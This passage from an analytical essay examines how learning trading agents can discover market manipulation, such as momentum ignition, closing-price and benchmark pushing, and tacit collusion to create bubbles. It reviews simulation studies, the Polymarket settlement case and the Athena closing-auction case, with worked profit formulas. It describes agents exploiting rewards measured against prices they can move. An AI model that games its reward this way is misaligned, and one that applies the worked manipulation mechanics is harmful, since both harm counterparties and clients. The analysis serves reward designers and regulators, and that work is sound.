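An agent trading alone in the numerical market loses $4,000 if it buys 10,000 shares at once and then sells them. Adding trend followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, can turn that loss into a profit without any change to the impact formula.

### A round trip with followers

Suppose the followers buy φ shares for every dollar the agent raises the price, and sell φ shares for every dollar it lowers the price. If φ is 5,000, the agent's round trip goes as follows.

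| Step | Midpoint before | Midpoint after | Average price per share, with temporary impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent buys 10,000 shares | $100.00 | $101.00 | $100.70 |
| Followers buy 5,000 | $101.00 | $101.50 | $101.35 |
| Agent sells 10,000 | $101.50 | $100.50 | $100.80 |
| Followers sell 5,000 | $100.50 | $100.00 | $100.15 |

The agent makes ten cents a share, or $1,000. The followers lose $1.20 a share, or $6,000, of which $1,000 is the cost of their own temporary impact. The other $5,000 is what the agent gains before it pays $4,000 for its temporary impact.

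In general, buying Q shares raises the midpoint by λQ. The followers then buy φλQ shares, which raises it by another φλ²Q. The agent's average purchase takes place ½λQ above the starting price, and its average sale takes place ½λQ + φλ²Q above it. The agent's own permanent impact cancels, leaving only the rise that the followers caused. Temporary impact costs κQ per share on each of the two trades, so

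profit = φλ²Q² − 2κQ²

Both terms grow with Q², so the size of the trade does not affect whether it is profitable. The agent makes money if φ is greater than 2κ/λ², which is 4,000 shares per dollar in the numerical market. Above that level, larger trades earn more until the followers run out of money. The total cost of a fixed charge per share grows only with Q, so the charge makes small round trips unprofitable but not large ones. With a charge of one cent a share and φ at 5,000, the agent breaks even at 2,000 shares and makes money on anything larger.

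The followers' purchases act like delayed permanent impact. The agent doesn't pay for the extra price rise when it buys, but benefits from it when it sells. A simulator that adds permanent impact one step late creates the same kind of profit, but that is a coding error its programmer can correct. In momentum ignition, the delay comes from other traders' orders, even when the code is correct.

### How large the charge would have to be

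A κ of at least ½φλ² removes the profit. When φ is 5,000, this minimum is $0.25 per 10,000 shares, only 25% more than the actual cost of $0.20. But the designer has to know φ to choose this value, and φ does not appear in the reward.

The required charge also depends on whether the followers respond to price rises that their own buying causes. If they do, each round of buying sets off another that is φλ times as large. The table compares the two cases for a round trip of one purchase and one sale.

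| φ (shares per dollar) | Agent's profit on 10,000 shares if followers react once | κ needed per 10,000 shares if followers react once | κ needed if they also react to one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | −$2,000 | $0.10 | $0.13 |
| 5,000 | $1,000 | $0.25 | $0.50 |
| 8,000 | $4,000 | $0.40 | $2.00 |
| 10,000 | $6,000 | $0.50 | No value is enough |

In the last case, each round of buying is as large as the one before, so the price keeps rising until something outside the model stops it.

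The agent's profit also depends on how quickly the followers respond. Suppose φ is 5,000 and the agent splits its round trip into ten purchases and ten sales. If the followers respond to every trade immediately, they raise the price of the agent's later purchases and lower the price of its later sales. The profit falls to $100, and the κ needed to remove it stays at $0.25. If the followers wait until the agent has finished buying, and then until it has finished selling, the agent pays only $400 in temporary impact and keeps $4,600. Removing that profit would take a κ of $2.50.

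Raising λ in a simulator makes the problem worse, because the agent's gain grows with the square of λ. Doubling λ raises the followers' contribution from $5,000 to $20,000, while the temporary cost stays at $4,000.

An inflated κ also makes honest execution worse. In Almgren and Chriss's worked example, the best schedule sells 458,000 of one million shares on the first day. If the reward charged twice the true temporary cost, which is what φ = 8,000 would require in the numerical market, the agent would sell only about 363,000 that day. Holding more shares for longer would raise the standard deviation of its cost from $603,000 to about $750,000.

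### Why volatility and volume do not reveal φ

Designers often calculate impact costs from an asset's volatility and trading volume, as Abbade and Costa do. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that volatility and volume can stand in for φ. It compares two markets that receive the same kind of random news. In one, a group of traders always trades in the direction of the last price move, while in the other, an equally large group always trades against it.

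Aldridge proves that the two markets have the same distribution of single-period returns and the same turnover. A charge based on volatility and volume would therefore be the same in both, although a trader could profit from followers in only one.

The two markets differ in the order of their returns. If the traders' effect on the price equals one standard deviation of the news, a run of falling prices lasts an average of 6.3 periods in the market with followers and 1.2 periods in the other.

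A designer could look for this pattern by counting how often the price moves in the same direction twice in a row. Let s be the standard deviation of the news, β the size of the traders' effect on the price, and δ an acceptable chance of error. For normally distributed news and β no larger than s, Aldridge proves that the count identifies the type of market correctly if the number of returns is at least

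9 × (s/β)² × ln(1/δ)

If β is a tenth of s and the designer accepts a 5% chance of error, about 2,700 returns are enough. This test shows only the direction of the effect, so the designer would still have to estimate its size, which might change before the agent starts trading.

### Small traders who join in

To ignite momentum, an agent has to be large enough to move the price. Aldridge also studies traders who are each too small to do so. They trade cryptocurrency on an automated exchange, which sets the price by a formula based on the amounts of two assets it holds. A group of followers trades in the direction of the last price move, and each small trader can join them for one period, trade against them, or stay out.

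Let h be the number of units the followers trade each period, and q the chance that the price keeps moving in the same direction. The expected profit per unit from joining is

profit = λhq − fee

The small traders' own impact cancels, as it does in the agent's round trip. Their trades enter the formula only through q, because joining the trend makes it more likely to continue. Traders who take the opposite side lose λhq plus the fee, so in this market trading against the trend is unprofitable for anyone who pays a fee.

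In Aldridge's example, λ is 1 and h is 0.3. Joining the trend earns 0.185 before the fee if nobody else joins, and 0.216 if everyone does. A fee of 0.2 falls between these amounts, so two outcomes are possible. If 15% of the traders join at the start, they learn to stop and the share falls to 0.9%, but if 40% join at the start, the share rises to 98%. In the second case, runs of falling prices last 3.6 periods on average, compared with 2.6 when only the original followers are present.

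In this example, any fee above 0.216 removes these traders. Under Aldridge's formula, doubling the number of followers raises that threshold to 0.47. A designer or exchange that sets a fee without knowing h has the same problem as one that sets κ without knowing φ.

The idea that informed traders may strengthen a trend is much older. Aldridge cites a 1990 paper in which J. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann showed that rational speculators may amplify the price moves of positive-feedback traders instead of resisting them. Those speculators understood their market, whereas a learning program would have to find the strategy by trial and error.

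### A genetic algorithm that bought ahead of trend followers

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) had already pointed out that price impact is an extra cost for most honest traders but a source of profit for a manipulator. It modelled spoofing, which means placing large orders without intending to fill them, as a reinforcement-learning problem. But the agent had a separate set of actions labelled as manipulative, which could remove an obstacle representing poor liquidity. The experiment could show when manipulation was the best choice, but not whether an agent would learn to manipulate through ordinary buying and selling.

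In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) tested that second possibility with a genetic algorithm that was not instructed to manipulate the market. The algorithm starts with many candidate strategies, scores each one, and forms the next generation by combining and randomly altering the best. The candidates traded in an artificial market where the other participants, including trend followers, used fixed rules.

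The algorithm settled on a strategy of buying first, which raised the price and led trend followers to buy, and then selling to them at the higher price. No manipulation appeared in a comparison run where Mizuta used prices that did not respond to the algorithm's orders.

Price impact was therefore necessary for the strategy. The program paid for its impact through the prices at which it traded, but the same impact also triggered the followers' purchases, which gained the program more than the impact cost it. In the follower model, a large enough extra charge would have removed the profit, but the charge required would have depended on how strongly Mizuta's trend followers reacted.

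Mizuta also reported only one run and evaluated the strategy in the same simulated conditions in which the algorithm had found it, so some of the profit may have come from fitting that particular sequence of events. The trend followers could not learn from their losses. The experiment shows that an algorithm searching for profit can find momentum ignition when the strategy is profitable, but it is weak evidence of how often this would happen or how much the strategy would earn elsewhere.

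*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) distinguishes Mizuta's result from its own, which came from a nonlinear impact formula. Mizuta's comparison run cannot separate these two sources of profit, because switching off price impact removes both.

Removing only the followers can separate them. When Zhou and colleagues did this, the price cycles barely changed, but they used a simplified market in which the followers' orders were already scaled down to less than 1% of the agent's. The test therefore doesn't show how much the 20,000 followers contributed in the full simulation.

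Zhou and colleagues trained the agent in the full simulation with an evolutionary algorithm. It earned an average of 38% over 2,000 trading days. In a typical cycle, it bought for about 26 days, pushed the price up for 38 and sold for 130. It pushed the price up partly with wash trades, which the designers had made available and programmed to raise the price. Without that programmed effect, the cycles continued and the average return rose slightly.

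Calling an agent a manipulator also doesn't show that it learned to manipulate. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) used hourly cryptocurrency prices to train an agent they named the "manipulator". Its reward included a bonus for turnover, as a stand-in for front-running and wash trading. Its trades could not move the recorded prices, so it could not learn that other traders would follow it.

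### Speculators that plan ahead

Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji study several learning agents that trade in the same market. The abstract of their working paper, in Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2026), describes three groups. Positive-feedback investors follow trends. Arbitrageurs trade against mispricing, but can do so only to a limited extent. A few speculators have information about the asset's value, and each is large enough to affect the price.

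The researchers replace the speculators with learning algorithms. Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, explains that these use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of the expected payoff from each action in each state of the market. After every trade, the program blends the result into its earlier estimate:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × latest result

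where w is the weight on new experience. The latest result includes the profit from the trade and an estimate of what the next state is worth. The program usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another, less often as training goes on.

Goldstein calls the basic version "reactive", because it responds to past outcomes. The version in the manipulation experiments, which Goldstein calls "AI planning" or "coupled Q-learning", also has some structure for anticipating how its actions will affect later conditions.

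The follower model shows why planning could matter. Suppose the asset is worth $100, and the agent's reward for each share traded is the difference between the price and that value. Buying 10,000 shares at an average of $100.70 earns a reward of −$7,000. Selling them at $100.80 earns $8,000. An agent that judged the purchase only by its immediate reward would learn to avoid it. Even an agent that looked one step ahead would avoid the purchase if it discounted the next reward by more than 12.5%.

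In the experiments, the planning speculators start with a real change in the asset's value. If the value rises, they buy aggressively together and push the price well above it, and the feedback investors buy too. The speculators then sell their holdings together, and the price returns to the asset's value. They can do the reverse when the value falls. Goldstein reports that the reactive algorithms did not behave this way.

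Speculators have difficulty coordinating because each has a reason to sell before the others. In the numerical market, suppose speculators A and B each bought 5,000 shares, and the followers have raised the price to $101.50. If A sells first, it gets an average midpoint of $101.25, and B gets $100.75. The first seller receives $2,500 more than the second, so a plan to wait for the top and then sell together may fail. The working paper's abstract calls this problem time inconsistency.

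It also names weak punishment as an obstacle. If a speculator doesn't join the initial buying, a large bubble may never form, which leaves the others little means of punishing the defector. Despite both problems, the planning algorithms learned to coordinate without communicating, through what the abstract calls compounded price-trigger rules. In a simple price-trigger rule, traders cooperate until the price crosses a threshold, then turn aggressive. Goldstein says the rules behind the bubbles are more complicated.

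An impact penalty can also be weaker against a group if each agent is penalized only for its own orders. Suppose five agents each buy and sell 2,000 shares in the numerical market. Together they move the price as far as one agent trading 10,000 shares, but a quadratic penalty charges them $160 each, or $800 in total, instead of $4,000. To remove a combined gain of $5,000, the designers would have to set the penalty's κ at $1.25 per 10,000 shares, instead of the $0.25 that would stop a single agent.

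The result depends on how strongly other traders follow the price. According to the abstract, the speculators converge on creating and exploiting bubbles when feedback trading is strong. Goldstein argues that there is little reason to doubt that learning algorithms would behave the same way outside the laboratory, because a program cannot distinguish the two settings. This is a reasonable argument about the speculators, but researchers chose how the simulation's feedback investors and arbitrageurs would behave. If real investors follow prices less strongly than the simulated ones, the same speculators may have nothing to exploit.

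### Arbitrageurs and market makers

The profit from manipulation depends on the net buying that a price rise attracts, because traders who sell into the rise offset the followers' purchases. If arbitrageurs in the numerical market sell 1,000 shares for every dollar the price rises, the net value of φ falls from 5,000 to 4,000 and the agent's profit falls to zero.

Aldridge and colleagues compared the variance of two-hour returns with twice the variance of one-hour returns for three cryptocurrencies between March 2024 and February 2026. A ratio of 1 means that one hour's return does not help to predict the next, and a higher ratio means that rises tend to follow rises. The ratios were between 1.010 and 1.017, and none differed significantly from 1. Traders who follow price moves may have been active, but they did not create a detectable trend from one hour to the next. The two-year average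 could still hide strong following over a few minutes or on particular days.

Arbitrageurs can resist a false trend only if they have a reason to expect the price to return. In Aldridge's model, taking the opposite side always loses money, partly because traders have no outside estimate of the asset's value to trade on. Market makers do resist the trend, earning a spread for taking the followers' orders. In the example with h = 0.3, they shorten the average run of falling prices from 2.6 periods to 2.0.

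That protection can disappear suddenly. As more small traders join the trend, the market makers' losses grow. In an example where the spread is 0.2, all the market makers leave once the quantity joining passes 0.51, and they return only when it falls below 0.21. An agent's purchases could therefore meet resistance on most days and attract followers on others. A penalty set for an average day would be too small on the days when pushing the price is profitable.

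### Price noise

Random price movements make momentum ignition harder to learn. If the price change between the agent's purchase and sale has a standard deviation of $1, the profit on 10,000 shares has a standard deviation of $10,000. The expected profit in the numerical market is only $1,000, so the agent would need about 400 round trips for its average profit to be two standard errors above zero. A simulator can run these quickly, but in a live market φ might change before the agent completes them.

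In Aldridge's model, noise also lowers the expected profit from joining a trend, because it makes the trend less likely to continue. But q never falls below one half as long as the followers are there, so joining still earns at least half of λh before the fee.

Noise can also affect how agents learn to cooperate. In an earlier study without bubbles by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, learning speculators traded less aggressively than competition would predict when noise was low or high, but not in between. Goldstein reports that the speculators used price triggers at low noise. At high noise, they had abandoned aggressive trading after a few bad experiences, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". Trading less aggressively raised their profits in both cases, but only the price triggers resemble how the planning speculators coordinated their bubbles.

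### Followers who learn

The followers in the numerical market lose $6,000 each time the agent fools them, which gives them a reason to stop following price moves. The agent makes $1,000 when they respond and loses $4,000 when they don't, so it needs them to respond at least 80% of the time to break even.

Real followers may still tolerate some false trends. Suppose they make $2,000 whenever a rise reflects good news and lose $6,000 whenever an agent caused it. Following is profitable on average if fewer than a quarter of the rises are false. An agent that manipulated only occasionally could keep finding followers, even if they all knew that manipulation happened. Some orders that behave like trend following, such as stop-loss orders, also trigger automatically once placed.

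Some followers may be AI systems. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) placed agents based on language models in a simulated asset market. The agents extrapolated heavily from past prices and acted strongly on those beliefs, and during bubbles their written reasoning shifted towards chasing momentum. The study also found that instructions could change these habits, so a developer could make such agents less willing to follow a rise. Without such instructions, many copies of one model might respond similarly to a push, which would make φ larger and easier to predict.

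Human followers may have more trouble adapting. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that AI agents can learn how people respond while people may be unable to anticipate the agents. The argument is theoretical and may overstate the difficulty here, because a follower can notice repeated losses after sharp rises without understanding an agent's strategy.

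### What is known about deployed systems

No deployed reinforcement-learning system is publicly known to have taught itself momentum ignition, though the technology is already used in trading. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji cite an SEC-approved Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning and write that major hedge funds are adopting AI. Neither fact is evidence that these systems manipulate prices, and a program that only fills orders in one direction could not make the round trip that momentum ignition requires.

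The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has happened. Goldstein notes that researchers have no data on which market participants use which algorithms. Trading records could also be hard to interpret, because the planning speculators in the simulations begin buying when the asset's value really has risen, so their early purchases look like those of any informed trader. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need to know how much of the later price rise came from the news and how much from traders following the first purchases.

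## Pushing the closing price when another payoff depends on it

An agent that holds a contract on the share price can gain from raising that price even if no other traders follow its purchases, which momentum ignition requires them to do. It can buy shares just before the market closes to raise the closing price, collect more on the contract, and sell the shares later at a loss. US regulators have accused Athena Capital Research of manipulating closing prices, and Indian regulators have accused Jane Street of doing so.

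Suppose the contract pays the closing price in cash on H units. The agent buys Q shares in one trade before the close, which raises the closing price by λQ and the payout by HλQ. The share price then returns to its original level, and the agent sells at that level. It loses only what it overpaid for the shares, so

profit = HλQ − (½λ + κ)Q²

The gain grows in proportion to Q and the cost in proportion to Q², so a small enough purchase is profitable no matter how large κ is. In the numerical market with H at 10,000, the first share the agent buys adds $1 to the payout and costs less than a hundredth of a cent in price impact.

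The most profitable purchase is Hλ/(λ + 2κ) shares, and it earns H²λ²/(2λ + 4κ). The last column of the table gives the temporary cost an honest buyer would pay, at the same κ, to buy 10,000 shares in ten trades.

| κ per 10,000 shares | Best purchase | Profit | Charge to the honest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 (the true cost) | 7,143 shares | $3,571 | $200 |
| $0.40 | 5,556 shares | $2,778 | $400 |
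| $2.00 | 2,000 shares | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| $20.00 | 244 shares | $122 | $20,000 |

In the first row, the agent raises the closing price by 71 cents, collects an extra $7,143 on the contract and loses half of that on the shares. Making κ a hundred times larger shrinks the purchase but doesn't eliminate it, and it makes honest trading extremely expensive. With trend followers, a finite κ was usually enough to prevent manipulation because their contribution to the profit also grew with Q².

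The agent can also avoid much of the effect of a higher κ by splitting its purchase. With κ at $2.00, buying in ten trades returns the best purchase and the profit to their values in the first row. A fixed charge per share works better against small holdings. If the agent pays one cent a share on both the purchase and the sale, pushing the price is unprofitable with a holding of 200 units or fewer. With 10,000 units, the charge would have to be 50 cents a share each way to make it unprofitable.

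If the higher price lasts until the agent sells, the trade is even more profitable at the true κ. The permanent impacts of the purchase and the sale then cancel, so the agent loses only the temporary cost of each. Its most profitable purchase rises to 12,500 shares and its profit to $6,250.

### Options and competing traders

Horst and Naujokat (2009), in *Illiquidity and Derivative Valuation*, add cash-settled options to the Almgren–Chriss model. An option's value may respond strongly to the share price or hardly at all, so the incentive to push varies. For a single trader who cares only about expected profit, the best buying speed is

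speed = (λ / 2κ) × (rise in the option's value per dollar rise in the share price)

Doubling κ halves the speed but never reduces it to zero. Horst and Naujokat also add a bid-ask spread and find that wider spreads reduce both the trading and the profit.

Other traders can offset the push if they know about it. Horst and Naujokat add competitors who hold no options but understand the option holder's incentive, and the total push shrinks towards zero as their number grows. For a contract that pays the closing price itself, their formula implies that eight competitors would cut the total push to a fifth. A simulator that generates prices from a formula has no such competitors, so it probably overstates what an agent could earn.

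A fixed λ can exaggerate the profit for a similar reason. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) models a market maker who knows that a late purchase may be an attempt to move the settlement price. The more often the manipulator pushes, the less the market maker moves the price in response, so the manipulator does best to push only some of the time.

### Contracts that pay all or nothing

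Some contracts pay a fixed amount if the price finishes at or above a set level, and nothing otherwise. Suppose one pays $10,000 if the share closes at $100.05 or higher, and the price just before the close is $100. Buying 500 shares lifts the price by the necessary five cents and costs $17.50. With κ ten times larger, it costs $62.50, still far less than the payout. If the price were $5 below the level, the push would cost $175,000, far more than the payout. The incentive is therefore strongest when the price is just short of the level shortly before settlement. In Horst and Naujokat's model, this is also when the holder of such an option trades fastest.

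Dai and colleagues found this pattern in trading around a contract on Polymarket, a prediction market. The contract paid $1 if Bitcoin was higher at the end of a five-minute period than at the start. After it launched in February 2026, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each period. The increase was 3.9 times as large when the bet was close to even as in other periods. About a quarter of the price move in those close periods reversed within ten seconds, whereas a move caused by real news would have lasted.

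Trading in the contract was small compared with the Bitcoin market it disturbed. In a typical five-minute period, traders exchanged about 105,000 of the one-dollar contracts and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. Dai and colleagues considered whether people who had sold the contract were buying Bitcoin to hedge their risk, but some of the late orders overturned bets that the market had priced as at least 90% certain, when a seller would have had almost nothing left to hedge. The researchers could not observe whether a person or a program placed the orders, or whether a program had learned the strategy.

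### Changing the contract

In August 2026 Polymarket changed the payoff but not trading costs. It began settling the contract on an average price, which it soon calculated over the final 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds moved the settlement price only a sixth as much. Dai and colleagues report that the unusual order flow largely disappeared. They had also identified 921 accounts as likely manipulators. Together, these accounts made $7.4 million in the suspicious periods during the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in an equally long period after it. The drop in profit is weaker evidence than the change in order flow, because they chose those accounts for their earlier profits, and some would have done worse later anyway.

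In the numerical market, if the agent's purchase affects only a sixth of the average, the gain per share falls to a sixth and the best profit to a thirty-sixth, or about $99. A designer would have to make κ more than 120 times larger to get the same reduction. Averaging works less well if the impact lasts, because the agent can buy before the averaging period starts and raise the price for all of it. Dai and colleagues looked for signs that manipulators were spreading their orders over the full minute and found none.

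Another way to change the payoff is to deliver shares instead of cash. Horst and Naujokat show that, in their model, this removes the incentive to push up the closing price. A holder who receives 10,000 shares has to sell them to collect the money, and the sale pushes the price back down. When the permanent impacts are added up, the extra shares bought before the close add nothing to the profit but still incur a temporary-impact cost, so the agent does best not to push the price.

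### Rewards measured against a price the agent can move

An execution agent can have the same incentive without owning a derivative. Suppose its reward for buying X shares is the amount by which it beats the closing price:

reward = X × closing price − cash paid

The first term is exactly what a contract on X units would pay. In the numerical market, an agent that buys 10,000 shares at once just before the close pays $7,000 more than it would have at the arrival price. But its purchase leaves the price at $101, so it pays $3,000 less than the shares are worth at the closing price.

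| Purchase of 10,000 shares | Cost against the arrival price | Reward against the close |
|---|---|---|
| One trade in the morning, with the impact gone by the close | $7,000 | −$7,000 |
| One trade just before the close | $7,000 | $3,000 |
| Ten trades just before the close | $5,200 | $4,800 |
| One trade just before the close, with λ twice as large | $12,000 | $8,000 |

The first two purchases cost the client the same amount, but the reward is $10,000 higher for the one that disturbs the close. Raising κ lowers both rewards equally, so the difference remains. In the last row, the client pays $5,000 more because the market is thinner, yet the agent's reward rises by $5,000. An agent that can choose when to trade could learn to prefer times when its orders move the price most.

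Human dealers have had this incentive too. In currency markets, investors place "fix orders", which guarantee them a benchmark price before it is set. A dealer who has promised to sell at that price makes more money if it rises. *Banging the close* identifies these orders as a strong reason for the benchmark-rigging regulators found at some of the world's largest banks.

No published reinforcement-learning reward seems to use the closing price as its benchmark. Many use the arrival price, which the agent can't move because it is fixed before trading starts. For example, the rewards in *Optimal Execution Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) add up to implementation shortfall, which is measured against the arrival price. The reward revalues the unsold shares at the market price after every step, which could temporarily credit the agent with its own price impact, but the agent has to sell all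 its shares.

Several other studies use the volume-weighted average price (VWAP). According to *Two Kinds of Learning Algorithms for Continuous-Time VWAP Targeting Execution* (2024), the financial industry commonly measures price impact by comparing a trader's price with VWAP. But a large order also moves VWAP. If the agent buys its 10,000 shares first and other traders then exchange 30,000 shares at the new midpoint of $101, VWAP is $100.925, so the agent appears to have saved $2,250.

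Leaving the agent's own trades out of the average, as *Optimal trading* (2021) does to simplify its calculations, doesn't solve this. In the example, the remaining trades all took place at $101, so the agent's apparent saving would rise to $3,000.

The agent in *An Adaptive Dual-level Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Trade Execution* (2023) aims to match VWAP as closely as possible, because many financial firms care more about tracking VWAP than about trading profit. An agent with this goal gains nothing by beating VWAP, so it has less reason to push the price. But it also has little reason to avoid raising its own price and VWAP together. If it did all the trading in a market, it would match VWAP exactly at any price.

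The agent that de Witt and Pakkanen trained could move VWAP if it kept learning from live trades. But their reward gives the arrival price and VWAP equal weight, so price impact hidden by the change in VWAP would still lower the reward.

*Optimal Benchmarks from a Trader's Perspective* (Mitra, 2019) studies the trade-off between how easily an honest trader can attain a benchmark price and how well that price resists manipulation. Nobody can manipulate the arrival price after the fact, but a trader with a large order can't reliably match it. A trader can match the closing price by trading at the close, but can also move it.

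### An agent trained to move a benchmark

In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) gave a trading agent an outside holding and trained it with deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to choose actions. The paper appeared in 2023 with Michael Wellman as a co-author. The earlier *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2019) tested a hand-written manipulation strategy.

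In the 2019 simulation, ten background traders and one manipulator trade a single asset through a limit order book. The asset's value varies around 100,000. Traders arrive at random, estimate the value from noisy information, and offer to buy or sell one unit at a time. None may hold more than ten units or sell more than ten short. After 10,000 time steps, the simulator calculates a benchmark, which is the VWAP of every trade. The manipulator's score is

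score = gains from trading + holding × benchmark

where the holding is either 40 units or −40. There is no separate impact penalty. The manipulator pays for moving the benchmark by trading at prices that are worse than its own estimate of the asset's value.

The manipulator could shift its offers by 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 in the direction that favoured its holding. Shearer and colleagues looked for combinations of strategies in which no trader could do better by switching. In every market they tested, the manipulator chose a shift of 2,500, or 2.5% of the average value. It never chose the largest shift, as one would expect when the cost rises faster than the gain.

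The manipulator lost money on its trades but made back more than it lost on contracts tied to the benchmark. The background traders also did better, because the manipulator bought from them at high prices or sold to them at low ones. The losers were people outside the simulation who held the other side of those contracts. Trading also became less efficient, because the manipulator's offers led others to make trades they would not otherwise have wanted.

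Shearer and Rauterberg studied hand-written and learned strategies and report the same overall pattern for both. The manipulator accepted lower gains from trading in exchange for a much larger gain from its holding, and the combined gains of everyone in the market rose. The agent's reward included its full trading losses, and it still did better by manipulating.

The experiment is weaker evidence that an agent would discover benchmark manipulation unprompted, because the researchers put the outside holding directly into the agent's reward. They also gave the background traders simple strategies and assumed they didn't care about the benchmark. If some traders held contracts on the other side, they would have a reason to push the benchmark in the opposite direction.

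Background traders who sell to a benchmark manipulator at inflated prices have no reason to stop, unlike trend followers whom an agent has fooled. More intelligent counterparties might therefore discourage momentum ignition without doing much to discourage benchmark manipulation.

Later work has gone in other directions. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) lets a reinforcement-learning agent influence a simulated market by writing social media posts. In *Option market making with hedging-induced market impact* (2025), Aubert, Chevalier and Ly Vath train a neural network to quote option prices when its hedging trades move the underlying share. They prove that their model excludes several kinds of arbitrage and manipulation, but they derive only an upper limit on the gain from manipulation as the option expires.

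### Leaving the contract out of the reward

An agent that never sees the outside holding has no reason to push the price, provided the holding is also missing from its reward. H is then zero in the profit formula, so the purchase only costs money, and with even a small κ the agent learns to avoid it. A firm that trains its share-trading agent solely on implementation shortfall has removed the incentive, even if another desk owns a large derivative position.

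Hiding the holding from the agent's inputs protects much less if the payout still counts toward the reward. An agent whose firm always holds 10,000 units will learn that buying before the close raises its reward, even if it can't see the holding. If the firm is long 10,000 units on three days out of four and short 10,000 on the fourth, the average holding is 5,000. An agent that can't tell the days apart does best to buy 3,571 shares before every close, for an average profit of $893 a day. The average holding would have to be zero for the agent to have no reason to push the closing price.

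A payout can also influence which agent a firm uses after training. Suppose two agents trade equally well, except that one tends to buy 2,000 shares it doesn't need just before the close. This costs $280 and lowers its reward by that amount. But if the firm holds 10,000 units of the contract, the purchase also adds $2,000 to the payout. A manager who compares the agents by the firm's total profit will prefer the second agent, because the firm makes $1,720 a day more with it, even though neither agent's training reward included the contract's payout.

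If an agent's job is to hedge options, its reward has to include the options as well as the shares it trades. A reward based only on the shares would teach it not to hedge, because it wouldn't measure whether the share trades offset the options' gains and losses. Aubert and colleagues' market maker needs both in its reward for this reason, and it also has to follow hedging rules set by a regulator or by its firm.

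A designer could instead subtract only HλQ, the part of the payout that the agent's own trades caused. The agent would still gain or lose from price moves it didn't cause, so it would still have a reason to hedge. This is easy in a simulator with a known λ, but in a live market the designer would have to estimate λ.

This charge depends on the agent's holding as well as its order. For a purchase of 1,000 shares, the charge is $1,000 if the agent holds 10,000 units of the contract, zero if it holds none, and a credit of $1,000 if it is short 10,000 units. The temporary cost in the Almgren–Chriss formula is $20 in all three cases, and changing κ would change it equally in each.

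## Athena Capital Research and the Nasdaq closing auction

A trader can gain from a higher closing price without owning a derivative. A trader who has committed to sell 10,000 shares in the auction that sets the closing price receives an extra $100 for every cent the price rises, as would the holder of a contract on 10,000 units. On 16 October 2014 the SEC sanctioned Athena Capital Research, a New York trading firm, for manipulating closing prices to profit from such auction orders. The SEC (2014) called this the first manipulation case involving high-frequency trading, in which programs place orders within fractions of a second.

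The SEC found that Athena manipulated thousands of Nasdaq-listed stocks on almost every trading day from June to December 2009. In the last seconds before the close, Athena's trades made up more than 70% of Nasdaq's volume in the affected stocks. Yet Athena was small, with about $40 million in assets, according to Carberry, Little and Pell's *SEC Announces First-Ever Market Manipulation Case Against High-Frequency Trading Firm* (2014).

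### How Nasdaq set the closing price

Regular trading on Nasdaq ends at 4 p.m., and an auction called the Closing Cross then sets the official closing price. ITG's *Trading Around The Close* (2012) lists the orders traders can use in it. A market-on-close order fills at whatever price the auction produces, and a limit-on-close order sets the worst price the trader will accept. An imbalance-only order fills only if the other orders leave an excess on the opposite side.

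If traders want to buy 50,000 shares at the close and sell 40,000, the imbalance is 10,000 shares to buy, and somebody has to supply them. In 2009 Nasdaq published its first notice of each imbalance at 3:50 p.m., which gave other traders ten minutes to respond.

Nasdaq kept the auction price close to the last prices in regular trading to reduce volatility, Carberry and colleagues explain, but the rule also meant that a few late trades could affect the price of every share in the auction. Those trades affected imbalance-only orders even more directly. According to a finance forum discussion, *what are sell imbalance only orders*, an imbalance-only order to sell could fill only at or above the best ask at 4 p.m. A trader with such an order would raise its own minimum sale price by buying up the cheapest offers just before then.

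### Buying before the auction and selling in it

When Nasdaq announced a buy imbalance, Athena immediately entered an imbalance-only order to sell in the auction. It then bought shares in regular trading until just before 4 p.m., aiming to end the day with no position. For a sell imbalance, it did the reverse. The finance blog Zero Hedge reprinted the SEC's description of these steps in *HFT Firm Athena Engaged In Massive Closing Price Manipulation* (2014).

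Trading on imbalances is legal, as the trade publication Risk.net noted in *Athena price manipulation fine highlights risks of HFT*. It also supplies shares to people who want to buy at the close. But the trader risks a loss if the price falls after 3:50.

Athena reduced that risk by pushing the price. It called the purchases it made right after the notice "Meat" and those it made in the last seconds "Gravy", and it did nearly 60% of its buying or selling in the final two seconds. The timing mattered because price impact fades, and Athena needed it to last until the auction. Other sellers have nine minutes to bring the price back down after a purchase at 3:51, but almost no time after one at 3:59:59. An ordinary buyer spreads out its orders to let the impact fade.

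Trading late is not suspicious in itself, because ITG found that most algorithms for trading at the close also concentrated their regular trading just before it. Athena differed in that it bought before the auction and sold in it, so it gained from a higher auction price. A program that buys for a client both before and during the auction loses money if it raises the price.

Athena also needed its auction orders to fill, or it would be left holding shares it had bought at the raised price. According to the SEC, it used additional algorithms called "Collars" to get priority over competing orders. Eventually, more than 98% of its auction orders filled at least partly.

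### The cost of the late trades and the gain in the auction

In the numerical market, suppose an agent has an order to sell 10,000 shares in the auction. It buys 4,000 of those shares early at an average of $100, and the impact of those purchases has faded by the last two seconds. It then buys the other 6,000 in one trade, which lifts the midpoint to $100.60, and the auction takes place at that price.

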